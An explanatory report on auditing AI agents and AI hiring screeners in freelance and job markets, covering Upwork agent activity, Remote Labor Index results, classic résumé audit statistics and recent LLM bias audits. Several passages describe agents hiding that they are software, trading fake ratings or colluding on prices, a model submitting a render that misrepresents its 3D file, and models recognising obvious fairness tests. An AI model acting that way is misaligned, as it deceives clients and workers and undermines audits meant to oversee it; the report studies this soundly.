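# Auditing AI agents that compete with people for jobs and contracts

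## Where do AI agents take part in hiring and contract work?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending a bid or rejecting an application, with little or no human involvement. Job seekers and freelancers now use agents to find and apply for openings, and employers and clients use them to write job posts, search for candidates and sort the people who reply. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal.

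Before AI agents entered labour markets, some employers already passed over applicants because of their race or sex, and some sellers bought good reviews. Social scientists have long used correspondence audits to test for discrimination. A researcher sends employers matched fictitious applications that differ in one randomly assigned trait, often the name, and compares the replies. It is less clear how well such audits work when software writes the applications, reads them, or does both. It is also unclear whether they can detect agents that pass as people or that rig prices and ratings.

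Agents' activity is easiest to see on online freelance marketplaces, because one website handles the whole transaction. On Upwork, a large marketplace, clients bought $914 million of work in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's earnings call (Upwork, 2026).

### One job, from posting to payment

Suppose a tree-care company wants a one-minute animated advertisement and has already recorded the voiceover. It posts the job on a freelancing platform with a brief, a budget and a list of skills. The platform's matching system determines which freelancers see the post first and which it recommends to the company. Animators send proposals, each with a price, a short letter and some samples, and the company can look up their work history and ratings from past clients. The company messages a few of them and hires one. The animator delivers a draft, and the company asks for changes.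 Once the company accepts the work, it pays through the platform, which keeps a fee. The company and the animator then rate each other, and clients can see the animator's new rating when they next apply for a job.

An AI agent can bid for animation work as a human animator would. It can read new job posts, pick one, set a price, and write and submit the proposal. If it wins the contract, it can also try to make the animation. The account may show a person's name and photograph while the agent does all this.

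An agent can also act for the client. It can write the post, search for animators, question them and turn most of them down. A screener is software that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects applicants before a person decides. In ordinary employment, screeners commonly rank résumés before a recruiter opens any of them. On a freelance site, an agent may also look for a human to do a task that it cannot do itself. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, described such agents in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026). A startup called RentAHuman is betting that there will be more of them.

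The freelancing platform Upwork has its own AI system, Uma, which helps users with tasks from writing job descriptions to conducting interviews. Knowledge at Wharton describes Uma as helping freelancers write proposals and businesses evaluate candidates. The same company's software can therefore influence both a freelancer's proposal and the client's opinion of it.

Much of what looks like agent activity is a person using AI to write. A freelancer who asks a chatbot for a cover letter, reads it and sends it has used a tool. If the software picks the post, writes the letter and submits it before she has seen either, an agent has made the bid. The difference is who sends the result to the other party. The letter may be identical in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by reading it. In a borderline case, a freelancer who approves forty drafted proposals each morning with a single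 click is formally in charge, but she does so little that the software seems better described as an agent.

Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* reports that freelancers' use of AI is 71% augmentation and 29% automation. These figures describe how people use AI tools in their work and don't measure what share of bidders are agents.

### How much agents do on real platforms

Public evidence on the scale of agent activity comes almost entirely from Upwork's management. In March 2026, Brown told Edgecliffe-Johnson that agents were creating accounts and trying to post jobs, though the volume was small. She said they were "not very good at it" because they lacked a clear understanding of the work to be done.

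Those agents had to navigate a website designed for people. In August Upwork opened a server for outside agents that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Agents can use it to draft job posts or search for freelancers. Clients can do the same from inside ChatGPT or Claude, and freelancers can send proposals, messages and finished work without leaving an AI tool. With its third-quarter results Upwork also announced a public test version of Upwork Now, which connects an agent or a client with a freelancer who is online and ready to start immediately. Its competitor Fiverr is also rebuilding its site in response to what its chief executive regards as an upheaval in internet search, according to PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026).

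Brown told investors that the value of work started through the server grew more than 150% from September to October, but Upwork didn't publish either month's total. If September's total was $20,000, October's was a little over $50,000, which is negligible for a company that handles about $300 million a month. If September's total was $4 million, October's was above $10 million, or about 3% of the business. The server was also only a few months old, and new services can easily grow by large percentages.

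Even a base figure would not show how much work agents commissioned on their own, because Upwork did not separate those jobs from the ones clients ordered by typing into ChatGPT. It would also leave out losing bids, because it measures the value of work. No public count of agent bids seems to exist. On the same call, Upwork reported a much larger AI figure, $112 million of work in the quarter from "AI-skilled talent", up 55%, but that figure covers people whom clients hire for their knowledge of AI.

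Researchers have better data on what clients want. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from 10 November 2026, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects come with larger budgets and more hours. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the numbers. Fixed-price budgets were roughly 52% higher for AI-related postings than for other postings, after adjustment for the type of work and the month, while posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work ran to about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. These are associations from different samples of contracts, but together they suggest that the bigger budgets mostly pay for more work at about the same hourly rate. The data on prices and hours stop in April 2026, four months before the agent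 server opened.

Price seems to matter more in freelance hiring than it used to. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% after the release of ChatGPT in the job categories most exposed to language models. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less predictive of who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more predictive. Siddiq and Zhang had no records of proposals, so they could not see who or what was bidding. Still, if clients now give more weight to price, an AI agent that can work for very little has more reason to bid.

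### How well agents do paid freelance work

The evidence is much firmer on whether an agent can do the job once it has won it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most direct measure, a collection of real freelance projects that AI agents attempt from start to finish. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the developers collected 550 projects from 358 verified Upwork freelancers and kept 240, each with the client's brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and the time and money it took. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the brief and the files, and three human evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

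When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored near 21%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes these November scores from Anthropic's published comparisons. The best model can now do about two in five of these projects well enough that a client would pay for the work, and a bidder's choice of model makes a great difference.

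The tree-care advertisement is one of the projects in the index. The Center for AI Safety shows frames from several models' attempts at it and notes that the newer models produce smoother animation. In July it judged that a client would not accept Fable 5's version as finished work. Another example, a bathroom redesign, is more relevant to audits. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and a handsome "render" that came from an image generator and did not depict the 3D model. A client would have to open the 3D file to notice.

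Software is poor at noticing such problems. The center built an automated judge, an agent that opens each deliverable and inspects it as a client would, and adjusted its threshold to match human verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a client who lets such an agent accept work may well pay for many deliverables that a person would have sent back.

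The index covers only part of a freelancer's job. It leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, so it includes no bidding, negotiation over scope or requests for changes. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, and that a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Brand and Burnham's employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tried models on its own staff's regular tasks, which require gathering more context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, an average score of 65%. In a later round with six models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

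In Upwork's own tests of November 2025, agents working alone were "highly incapable" of finishing jobs, Brown told Edgecliffe-Johnson, and completion rates rose by 70% or more when a freelancer worked with them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives a similar account of the index that Upwork built on those tests. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about sixteenfold since November 2025, so Upwork's figures no longer show what an agent can do alone, though a human partner may still help a great deal.

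An agent that would fail at most jobs can still apply for all of them, because writing a proposal is far easier than making an animation and costs the agent's principal almost nothing.

### Unfair treatment, hidden identity and manipulation

Discrimination law distinguishes two forms of unfair treatment, and an auditor has to test for them differently. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. For example, the tree-care company's screener might receive the same proposal under a man's name and a woman's name, and reject only the woman's because of the name. Sending matched pairs of proposals is a good way to find disparate treatment.

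Disparate impact comes from a rule or tool that looks neutral but selects one protected group at a much lower rate without adequate justification. Suppose the screener rejects every animator with a gap of more than six months in their work history. The rule ignores sex, but if 60 of 100 men pass and only 36 of 100 women do, because more of the women have taken time out to raise children, the company would need to show that an unbroken work record is relevant to good animation. An auditor can't detect this problem by swapping the names on a proposal and has to compare selection rates across many applicants.

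Unfair treatment most plainly harms the applicants who lose work, and if many clients rely on the same screener, all of them may reject the same applicants. The client also loses when the best animator is among those rejected. A screener might also favour proposals written by an AI model over proposals that people wrote themselves. Honest applicants would then lose jobs even if no protected trait were involved.

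An agent that hides its identity can do harm even when its work is good. A client who believes that a particular animator is doing the job may share confidential files or pay extra for that person's judgement. Freelancers who do their own work lose contracts to a rival that the client doesn't know is an agent. Agents can also pose as clients, and an animator may spend an afternoon on a free sample for an agent that has a muddled brief and no authority to hire. Whether the agent's principal has broken a rule depends partly on the platform, and Upwork has its own terms for agents.

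Manipulation affects prices and reputations, the two signals clients rely on most when they choose among strangers. Someone who controls a group of agents could have them hire one another for trivial jobs and trade five-star ratings. These false ratings mislead clients and take work from freelancers who earned theirs. Agents that bid for different people or firms might settle on the same high price to charge clients, or agents that act for clients might hold down freelancers' pay. Researchers have begun to study such behaviour in simulated labour markets.

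## How does an audit study detect discrimination?

If a firm hires fewer Black applicants than white applicants with the same schooling, the reason could be race, or it could be something the employer saw in the résumés or interviews that researchers have no data on. An audit study avoids this problem because the researcher creates the applicants and controls how they differ.

### From paired testers to fictitious résumés

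In *Audit Studies*, Gaddis (2018) traces the method to activists and private organisations in the 1940s and 1950s. The first large published study came from England in 1968. William Wentworth Daniel and his team doubted that interviews would reveal how common racial discrimination was, so they sent people to ask for the same homes, jobs and services. They usually sent a white English applicant, a white immigrant and a Black applicant. The tests consistently found discrimination against the Black and immigrant applicants, and they helped persuade Parliament to outlaw racial discrimination in employment and housing that year.

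In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke ran the first correspondence audit, sending 256 written applications to 128 white-collar vacancies. Researchers in the United States continued to rely mostly on live testers for decades. In 1989 and 1990 the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, had matched pairs of testers apply for roughly 750 entry-level jobs in three cities. Hispanic and Black testers got fewer interviews and job offers than their white partners.

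Live testers can follow an application all the way to a job offer, but training cannot make two people identical in an interview (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*). Testers also know what the study is about and may unconsciously act to produce the result they expect. They are expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can distort the findings. Written applications avoid most of these problems at much lower cost. Researchers still run large résumé audits, as in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026).

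### A résumé experiment, step by step

Bertrand and Mullainathan wanted to know whether employers respond to race. American résumés don't normally state race, so the researchers signalled it with names. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to pick first names that were far more common among one race than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not perceive as Black.

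The researchers took real résumés from job-search websites and changed the schools and employers. They adapted Boston résumés for Chicago and Chicago résumés for Boston so that the fictitious applicants would not resemble local job seekers too closely. They sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality before adding names.

For most advertisements, the researchers chose four suitable résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly picked one of each pair to carry a Black-sounding name. The same résumé might carry the name Emily at one firm and Lakisha at another. Over thousands of draws, each group of names got the stronger résumés about equally often. If the replies differ by more than chance can explain, the names must be the cause.

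Between July 2001 and May 2002, the team answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. It sent 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names and the same number with Black-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the first group and 6.45% of the second. The callback gap, the difference between the two rates, was 3.2 percentage points. An applicant with a white-sounding name needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black-sounding name needed to send about 15. Having a white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of work experience.

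The pattern is hard to see in any single advertisement. If one firm called Emily and not Lakisha, it might have preferred Emily's résumé, because the two résumés were different. About 83% of the advertisements led to no callbacks. Of the employers who did call someone back, 111 favoured the white names, 46 favoured the Black names and the rest treated them equally. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if the names made no difference.

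### How many applications are enough?

Most applications get no reply, so a small audit can easily miss a real gap or find a large one by accident. If the true callback rates in two equally large groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of applications needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, which means the audit has a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance that the audit will detect a real gap of the stated size. The terms in square brackets measure how much yes-or-no replies vary by chance.

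To tell a 10% callback rate from 8%, an auditor needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 applications per group. Smaller gaps require many more applications because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 10% from 9% takes about 13,500 applications per group, while telling 10% from 5% takes only about 430. Bertrand and Mullainathan's sample was more than twice as large as needed to detect the gap they found. An audit of the same size would miss a gap between 10% and 8% about one time in three.

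### Which employers discriminate?

An average gap could mean that every employer discriminates a little or that a few discriminate a lot. To find out which, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 108 of the largest American companies between October 2019 and April 2021. They aimed to sample 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and to send every vacancy eight applications in four pairs. Each pair had one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name.

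Companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Kline and colleagues express this gap as 9% of the Black contact rate, while J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomised trials, expresses it as 8.2% of the white rate. The white rate was 50% higher than the Black rate in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, compared with 9% in Kline and colleagues' study, but much of that difference arises because the large companies in the latter contacted far more applicants of both races. The gap in percentage points fell only from 3.2 to 2.1.

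Sending the applications in pairs made the estimate of the racial gap much more precise. When each vacancy receives equal numbers of Black and white names, a manager who calls everyone, or no one, affects both groups equally. Kline and colleagues did not balance men's and women's names within vacancies, and the standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, was 0.30 points for the gap between the sexes, compared with 0.17 points for the racial gap. Without the pairing, they would have needed roughly three times as many applications to measure the racial gap equally well. But an employer who receives several similar applications may become suspicious, so the researchers left a day or two between pairs.

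Even 1,000 applications are too few to measure a two-point gap at a single company. The standard error for one company is about 1.5 points, so the observed gaps would differ between companies even if all discriminated equally. Kline and colleagues estimated how much of the variation was due to chance and subtracted it. The true gaps still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

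Identifying the worst companies requires more care, because running 108 tests will produce some false alarms. Thirty-one companies showed evidence of discrimination against Black applicants at the 5% level. Kline and colleagues estimated that at most 39% of the 108 companies, or about 42, did not discriminate against Black applicants. About 5% of those 42, or two companies, would show such evidence by chance, so about 7% of the 31 results would be false. They tightened the threshold until they expected no more than 5% of the results to be false. That left 23 companies, of which about one should be wrongly flagged. These 23 accounted for about 40% of the lost contacts.

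Many of the other companies probably discriminate too, but less. The same estimate implies that at least 61% of the companies discriminate to some degree, although allowing for sampling error, the share could be as low as 42%. Overall, the companies contacted men and women at almost exactly the same rate, but some clearly favoured men and others favoured women. An auditor who looked only at the average across all clients on a freelance platform could miss this kind of discrimination completely.

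### Social class, hidden variation and job offers

A name can suggest social class as well as race. If employers associate names such as Lakisha with a poor family, the experiment might be measuring prejudice about class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked birth records for the education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found little relationship between the mothers' education and callbacks. Kline and colleagues used many more names and found no detectable difference in callbacks between first names of the same race and sex.

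These checks make it unlikely that a few unusual names drove the results. They can't rule out that employers assume all applicants with Black names are poor. But an employer who infers poverty from an applicant's race and rejects her for it has still treated her differently because of race. Some employers may not notice the name or associate it with a race, which would make the measured gap too small. The gap also may not apply to the many Black Americans who don't have distinctively Black names.

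The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more technical objection in 1993. An employer sees only part of what makes a good worker. Two groups can have the same average hidden ability, but that ability may vary more in one group than in the other. Heckman and Siegelman showed that this difference alone can produce a callback gap, even if the employer holds everyone to the same standard.

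Suppose an employer calls applicants whose total quality seems likely to reach a certain bar, and all the fictitious résumés fall 1.5 units short of it. Only applicants with unusually high hidden ability would reach the bar. If hidden ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit among Black applicants and 1.2 among white applicants, 6.7% of the Black applicants and 10.6% of the white applicants would reach it. If callbacks match those rates, the gap is almost four percentage points, larger than the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found. With résumés 1.5 units above the bar, the rates would be 93.3% for Black applicants and 89.4% for white applicants, and the employer would appear to discriminate against white people.

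Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, showed how to correct for this if the résumés vary in quality. A better résumé makes less difference to a group's chances when hidden ability varies more in that group. In the example, an extra half unit of résumé quality moves Black applicants 0.5 standard deviations closer to the bar and white applicants only 0.42. Dividing 0.5 by 0.42 gives 1.2, the ratio of the white standard deviation to the Black one, which an auditor can use to convert both groups to the same scale. The white applicants' callback rate puts them 1.25 of their own standard deviations below the bar. That is 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 units, the same distance below it as the Black applicants, so the estimate of discrimination is correctly zero.

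Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent résumés of different quality, so Neumark could apply the correction to their data. The overall gap changed little, from about 3 points to between 2.4 and 2.7. But Neumark estimated that employers' lower valuation of Black applicants reduced their callbacks by 5.4 to 8.6 points, while greater hidden variation among them raised callbacks by 2.8 to 6.2 points. If that is right, the original experiment understated discrimination. The estimates are rough, though, with standard errors of about four points, and the difference in hidden variation was not statistically significant.

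The correction is valid only if a better résumé improves a Black applicant's perceived ability as much as a white applicant's. In the original experiment, higher quality raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Hidden variation could explain the smaller gain for Black names, but so could employers trusting Black applicants' credentials less. That would be discrimination, but the correction would wrongly count it as an effect of variance. An auditor can partly test the assumption by varying several qualifications. If only hidden variation differs, the effects of experience, honours and special skills should all be smaller for one group by the same factor. Neumark ran this test and did not reject the assumption.

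It is also debatable whether employers discriminate when they judge applicants by how much their racial group varies in traits that résumés don't show. Neumark argues that the legal literature does not treat this as discrimination, and that the effect arises largely because studies send résumés from a narrow range of quality. But these employers are using race to guess what an individual is like.

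Finally, a callback is only an invitation to talk. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they could not translate their result into a gap in hiring or pay. The Urban Institute's live testers did get as far as job offers, and the Black and Hispanic testers did worse at that stage too. Kline and colleagues cite research in which unequal callbacks predict later hiring decisions. A callback gap is therefore good evidence that employers treat applicants unequally at the first stage, but a poor measure of how many jobs or how much income people lose. Both résumé experiments covered only advertised jobs, and the larger one only entry-level jobs, so neither measured how clients choose among experienced freelancers.

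### When the decision-maker is software

A recruiter would notice two résumés that were identical except for the names Emily and Lakisha, so auditors have to send different résumés and average over many decisions. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) stresses that the resulting evidence is statistical, which makes it hard to prove that a particular rejection was discriminatory. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) develops methods for estimating whether an individual employer discriminates, to help regulators decide whom to investigate, but each employer provides only a few replies.

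An auditor with direct access to a screener can submit the same application twice, changing only the name. If the screener always gives the same output for the same input, one such pair shows whether the name changed the result for that application. Many AI models give slightly different answers each time, so the auditor has to repeat the test and compare averages. Thousands of repetitions may take only minutes, whereas the study by Kline and colleagues took a year and a half, including a break for the pandemic.

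Many screeners also produce a score, which contains more information than a callback. If changing the name on an application lowers its score from 71 to 68, the auditor can see the effect even if both scores lead to a rejection. Heckman and Siegelman's problem arises when an employer turns a judgement of quality into a yes or no, so scores also make it easier to handle. The auditor can submit weak, average and strong applications and see where a difference in scores would push someone below the employer's cutoff.

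Thousands of queries do not amount to thousands of independent applicants, however. Suppose an auditor submits m different résumés k times under each name. The variance of the estimated average gap is then

τ²/m + s²/(m × k)

where τ is how much the effect of the name differs from résumé to résumé, and s is the random variation in the gap from one run to the next. More repetitions reduce only the second term. If τ is 5 points on the score scale and the auditor has 20 résumés, the standard error cannot fall below 1.1 points even after a million queries. To learn how the screener treats applicants in general, the auditor needs more résumés, for more kinds of jobs.

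Very large samples also make trivial differences statistically significant. With a million varied applications per group and a callback rate near 10%, an audit has 80% power to detect a gap of about 0.12 percentage points. Almost any screener might fail such a test, so the auditor has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter.

Outside auditors seldom have direct access to an employer's screener, so they usually have to apply through its website. Kline and colleagues lost nine companies partway through their experiment because of technical obstacles. Testing a copy of the software is easier, but it leaves out the employer's own settings and the recruiter who sees the ranking and may ignore it.

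In that experiment, 83 of the 108 companies used another firm's online application system, and the sellers of these systems often advertise automated screening. The racial gap had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points between systems, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between companies. (The paper gives this share as 0.1%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) So the system seems to have mattered much less than the company using it. But the data end in April 2021. If many employers now use screeners built on the same few AI models, the supplier may matter more, and an audit of one popular screener could reveal a bias that affects applicants at thousands of firms.

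## Do AI screeners treat matched applicants differently by race or sex?

Some screeners now run on large language models that anyone can pay to use, so researchers can test those models without an employer's permission. They tell a model to act as a recruiter, give it applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and record its answers. In 2026 audits, recent models mostly treated Black and white applicants almost alike, and where they differed, they more often favoured Black applicants. Models tend to call back women slightly more often than men, but some suggest higher salaries for men.

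### Fourteen models, one applicant at a time

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapts the design that Kline and colleagues used to study large American companies. Gao and colleagues took about 6,000 entry-level job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model received one applicant at a time, along with the employer, job title and location, and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screen. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models from eight companies on all 24,024 pairs.

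OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. That is almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear gap.

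To check that a gap is not just chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which suits paired data. Most pairs carry no information about race, because the model gave both applicants the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo split 1,396 pairs. In 953 of them only the white-named applicant got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named applicant did. If race made no difference, each split would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour each side. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

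χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo that is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The four pairs for each posting are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also recalculated the uncertainty with the pairs grouped by posting. This changed none of their main conclusions.

The counts for six of the models show how the test works. The statistics in the last column follow from the formula.

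| Model | Callback rate | Only white name called | Only Black name called | Gap in points | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for white names | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names | 143 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | 1.04 for Black names | 46 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | 0.67 for Black names | 47 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | 0.14 for Black names | 0.6 |
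| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16 for Black names | 0.5 |

Gemma's gap is smaller than Qwen's, but the evidence for it is just as strong. Gemma reached different decisions on the two matched applicants in far fewer pairs, so chance alone would tend to produce a smaller gap.

GPT-oss-120b would pass this audit, yet in 2,803 pairs it called back one applicant and not the other, while calling back only 13% of applicants overall. These figures imply that when it called back at least one applicant in a pair, it called back only one about 60% of the time. Decisions often differed when the name changed, but the differences didn't consistently favor one race. Particular names may have mattered, or the model's answers may vary from run to run even with its randomness setting at zero. Either way, an applicant could lose an interview for no good reason, and comparing group averages would not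 reveal it.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal across generations of models. The evidence that newer models don't favour white names is broad, but the comparison uses only one older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which was unusual in accepting about nine applicants in ten. It rejected Black-named applicants roughly a quarter more often than white-named ones, so its gap looks more serious in rejection rates than in acceptance rates.

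The results for sex follow a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for a sex gap, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, had the largest gap.

### Hiding the audit from the model

In Martin Lukk's tests on charitable aid, AI models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time but penalised some minorities when they ranked appeals side by side, much as a recruiter compares applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups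 of four.

When auditors ask a model to rank four applications that are identical except for names suggesting four races, the purpose of the test is obvious. All five models gave all four applicants the same rank every time. But they also did so when the names all suggested one race and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties may therefore only mean that the models rank nearly identical applications equally. They do not show how a model would choose between applicants who really differ.

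Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison. Each disguised bundle contained four applications of different quality, one for each race, and the pairing of race and quality changed from bundle to bundle. Here is one arrangement of the sort they used:

| Bundle | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, strongest | Black, second-best | Hispanic, third-best | Asian, weakest |
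| 2 | Black, third-best | White, weakest | Asian, strongest | Hispanic, second-best |
| 3 | Hispanic, weakest | Asian, third-best | White, second-best | Black, strongest |
| 4 | Asian, second-best | Hispanic, strongest | Black, weakest | White, third-best |

Across the four bundles, each race appears once at every level of quality and once in every position in the list, though no single bundle looks like a test of fairness. If a model ranks Black applicants lower on average over many such sets, the reason can't be their qualifications or their position in the list.

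The disguise seems to have worked, although the models' answers depended on how the question was asked. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. Given a list of possible purposes, the models classified as fairness tests all of the transparent bundles, 70% of the disguised ones and 74% of placebo bundles, in which all the names came from the same group. The list itself must have suggested the answer. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for 89% of transparent bundles, 2% of disguised ones and none of the applications they had seen singly. These later answers may differ from what affected the models' decisions at the time.

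Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each with white applicants, and women with men, in every combination of three domains and three formats. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, similar to the one Kline and colleagues used. They also did not find the reversal between rating and ranking.

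A candidate's place in the list had a clearer effect. Being listed first in a disguised bundle improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between demographic groups on the same task was 0.049 standard deviations. The data are too noisy to establish that position matters more than demographics. But an employer's software has to list applicants in some order, and if it lists them by time of arrival, early applicants may gain an unearned advantage.

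### How much can a null result rule out?

An audit may find no disparity because its method can't detect one. Auditors can check for this with a planted control, a disparity of known size that they insert into the test data. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, 0.25 as 0.19, 0.10 as 0.08, and 0.05 as 0.03, but the last two estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. Their method can reliably detect the two larger disparities but not the two smaller ones, which are closer to the sizes in dispute.

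They also calculated equivalence bounds. The auditor names in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then checks whether the data exclude it. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin for rankings at 0.067 positions, the largest ranking disparity in Lukk's study. Their original hiring data could not exclude an effect that big, so they added 600 disguised bundles. The combined estimate was 0.008 positions, with a standard error of 0.027. The largest effect still compatible with the data, using the 90% interval that is standard for this test, is

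0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 positions

That is below the margin, so they could exclude a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one Lukk found. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, and this decision makes the conclusion a little weaker than if they had planned the collection. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking effects they could reliably detect were well above the margin, so a penalty as large as Lukk's might exist there.

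In one of their side tests, the models appeared to become biased against Black applicants by about 0.3 standard deviations after the instructions were reworded. But they had mistakenly assigned Black names to weaker applications, which had an average rating of 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. The effect disappeared once they compared the same applications. This sort of error is easy to make and hard to notice when software generates thousands of applications.

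### Why the two audits disagree

Gao and colleagues found significant racial gaps in most of the models they tested. Vohra and Ravikiran found none in theirs, but the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The two audits mostly tested different models. Gao and colleagues mostly used small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Vohra and Ravikiran used larger and often newer ones. Only Qwen3.5-397B appears in both papers. It favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the yes-or-no audit. In the other audit, it rated Black names 0.03 standard deviations higher, but this difference was not significant.

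The gaps are also small relative to what the second audit could detect. When a model accepts about half of applicants, a one-point gap is roughly 0.02 standard deviations, and Vohra and Ravikiran's rating test in hiring could reliably detect only effects above 0.05. The test found slightly higher ratings for Black applicants, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, and four of the five models rated them higher. This difference would have been significant as a single comparison, but it was not significant after correction for 36 comparisons.

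Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no test is harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' results. It found almost no gap, though on paper it could detect one of 0.47 points, which is smaller than eight of the gaps Gao and colleagues found. But the test used only 12 hiring applications, which ten names and five models turned into 600 decisions for each race. If those decisions had been independent, at the 56% acceptance rate, the standard error of the gap between two races would have been nearly 3 points, but Vohra and Ravikiran report 0.17. The most likely explanation is that any given model clearly accepted or clearly rejected most of the 12, so the name could hardly ever change the decision. If so, the small standard error applies to those 12 applications and not to applicants in general. Gao and colleagues' thousands of postings included many more borderline cases, and their models gave the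 two applicants different decisions in 2% to 15% of pairs.

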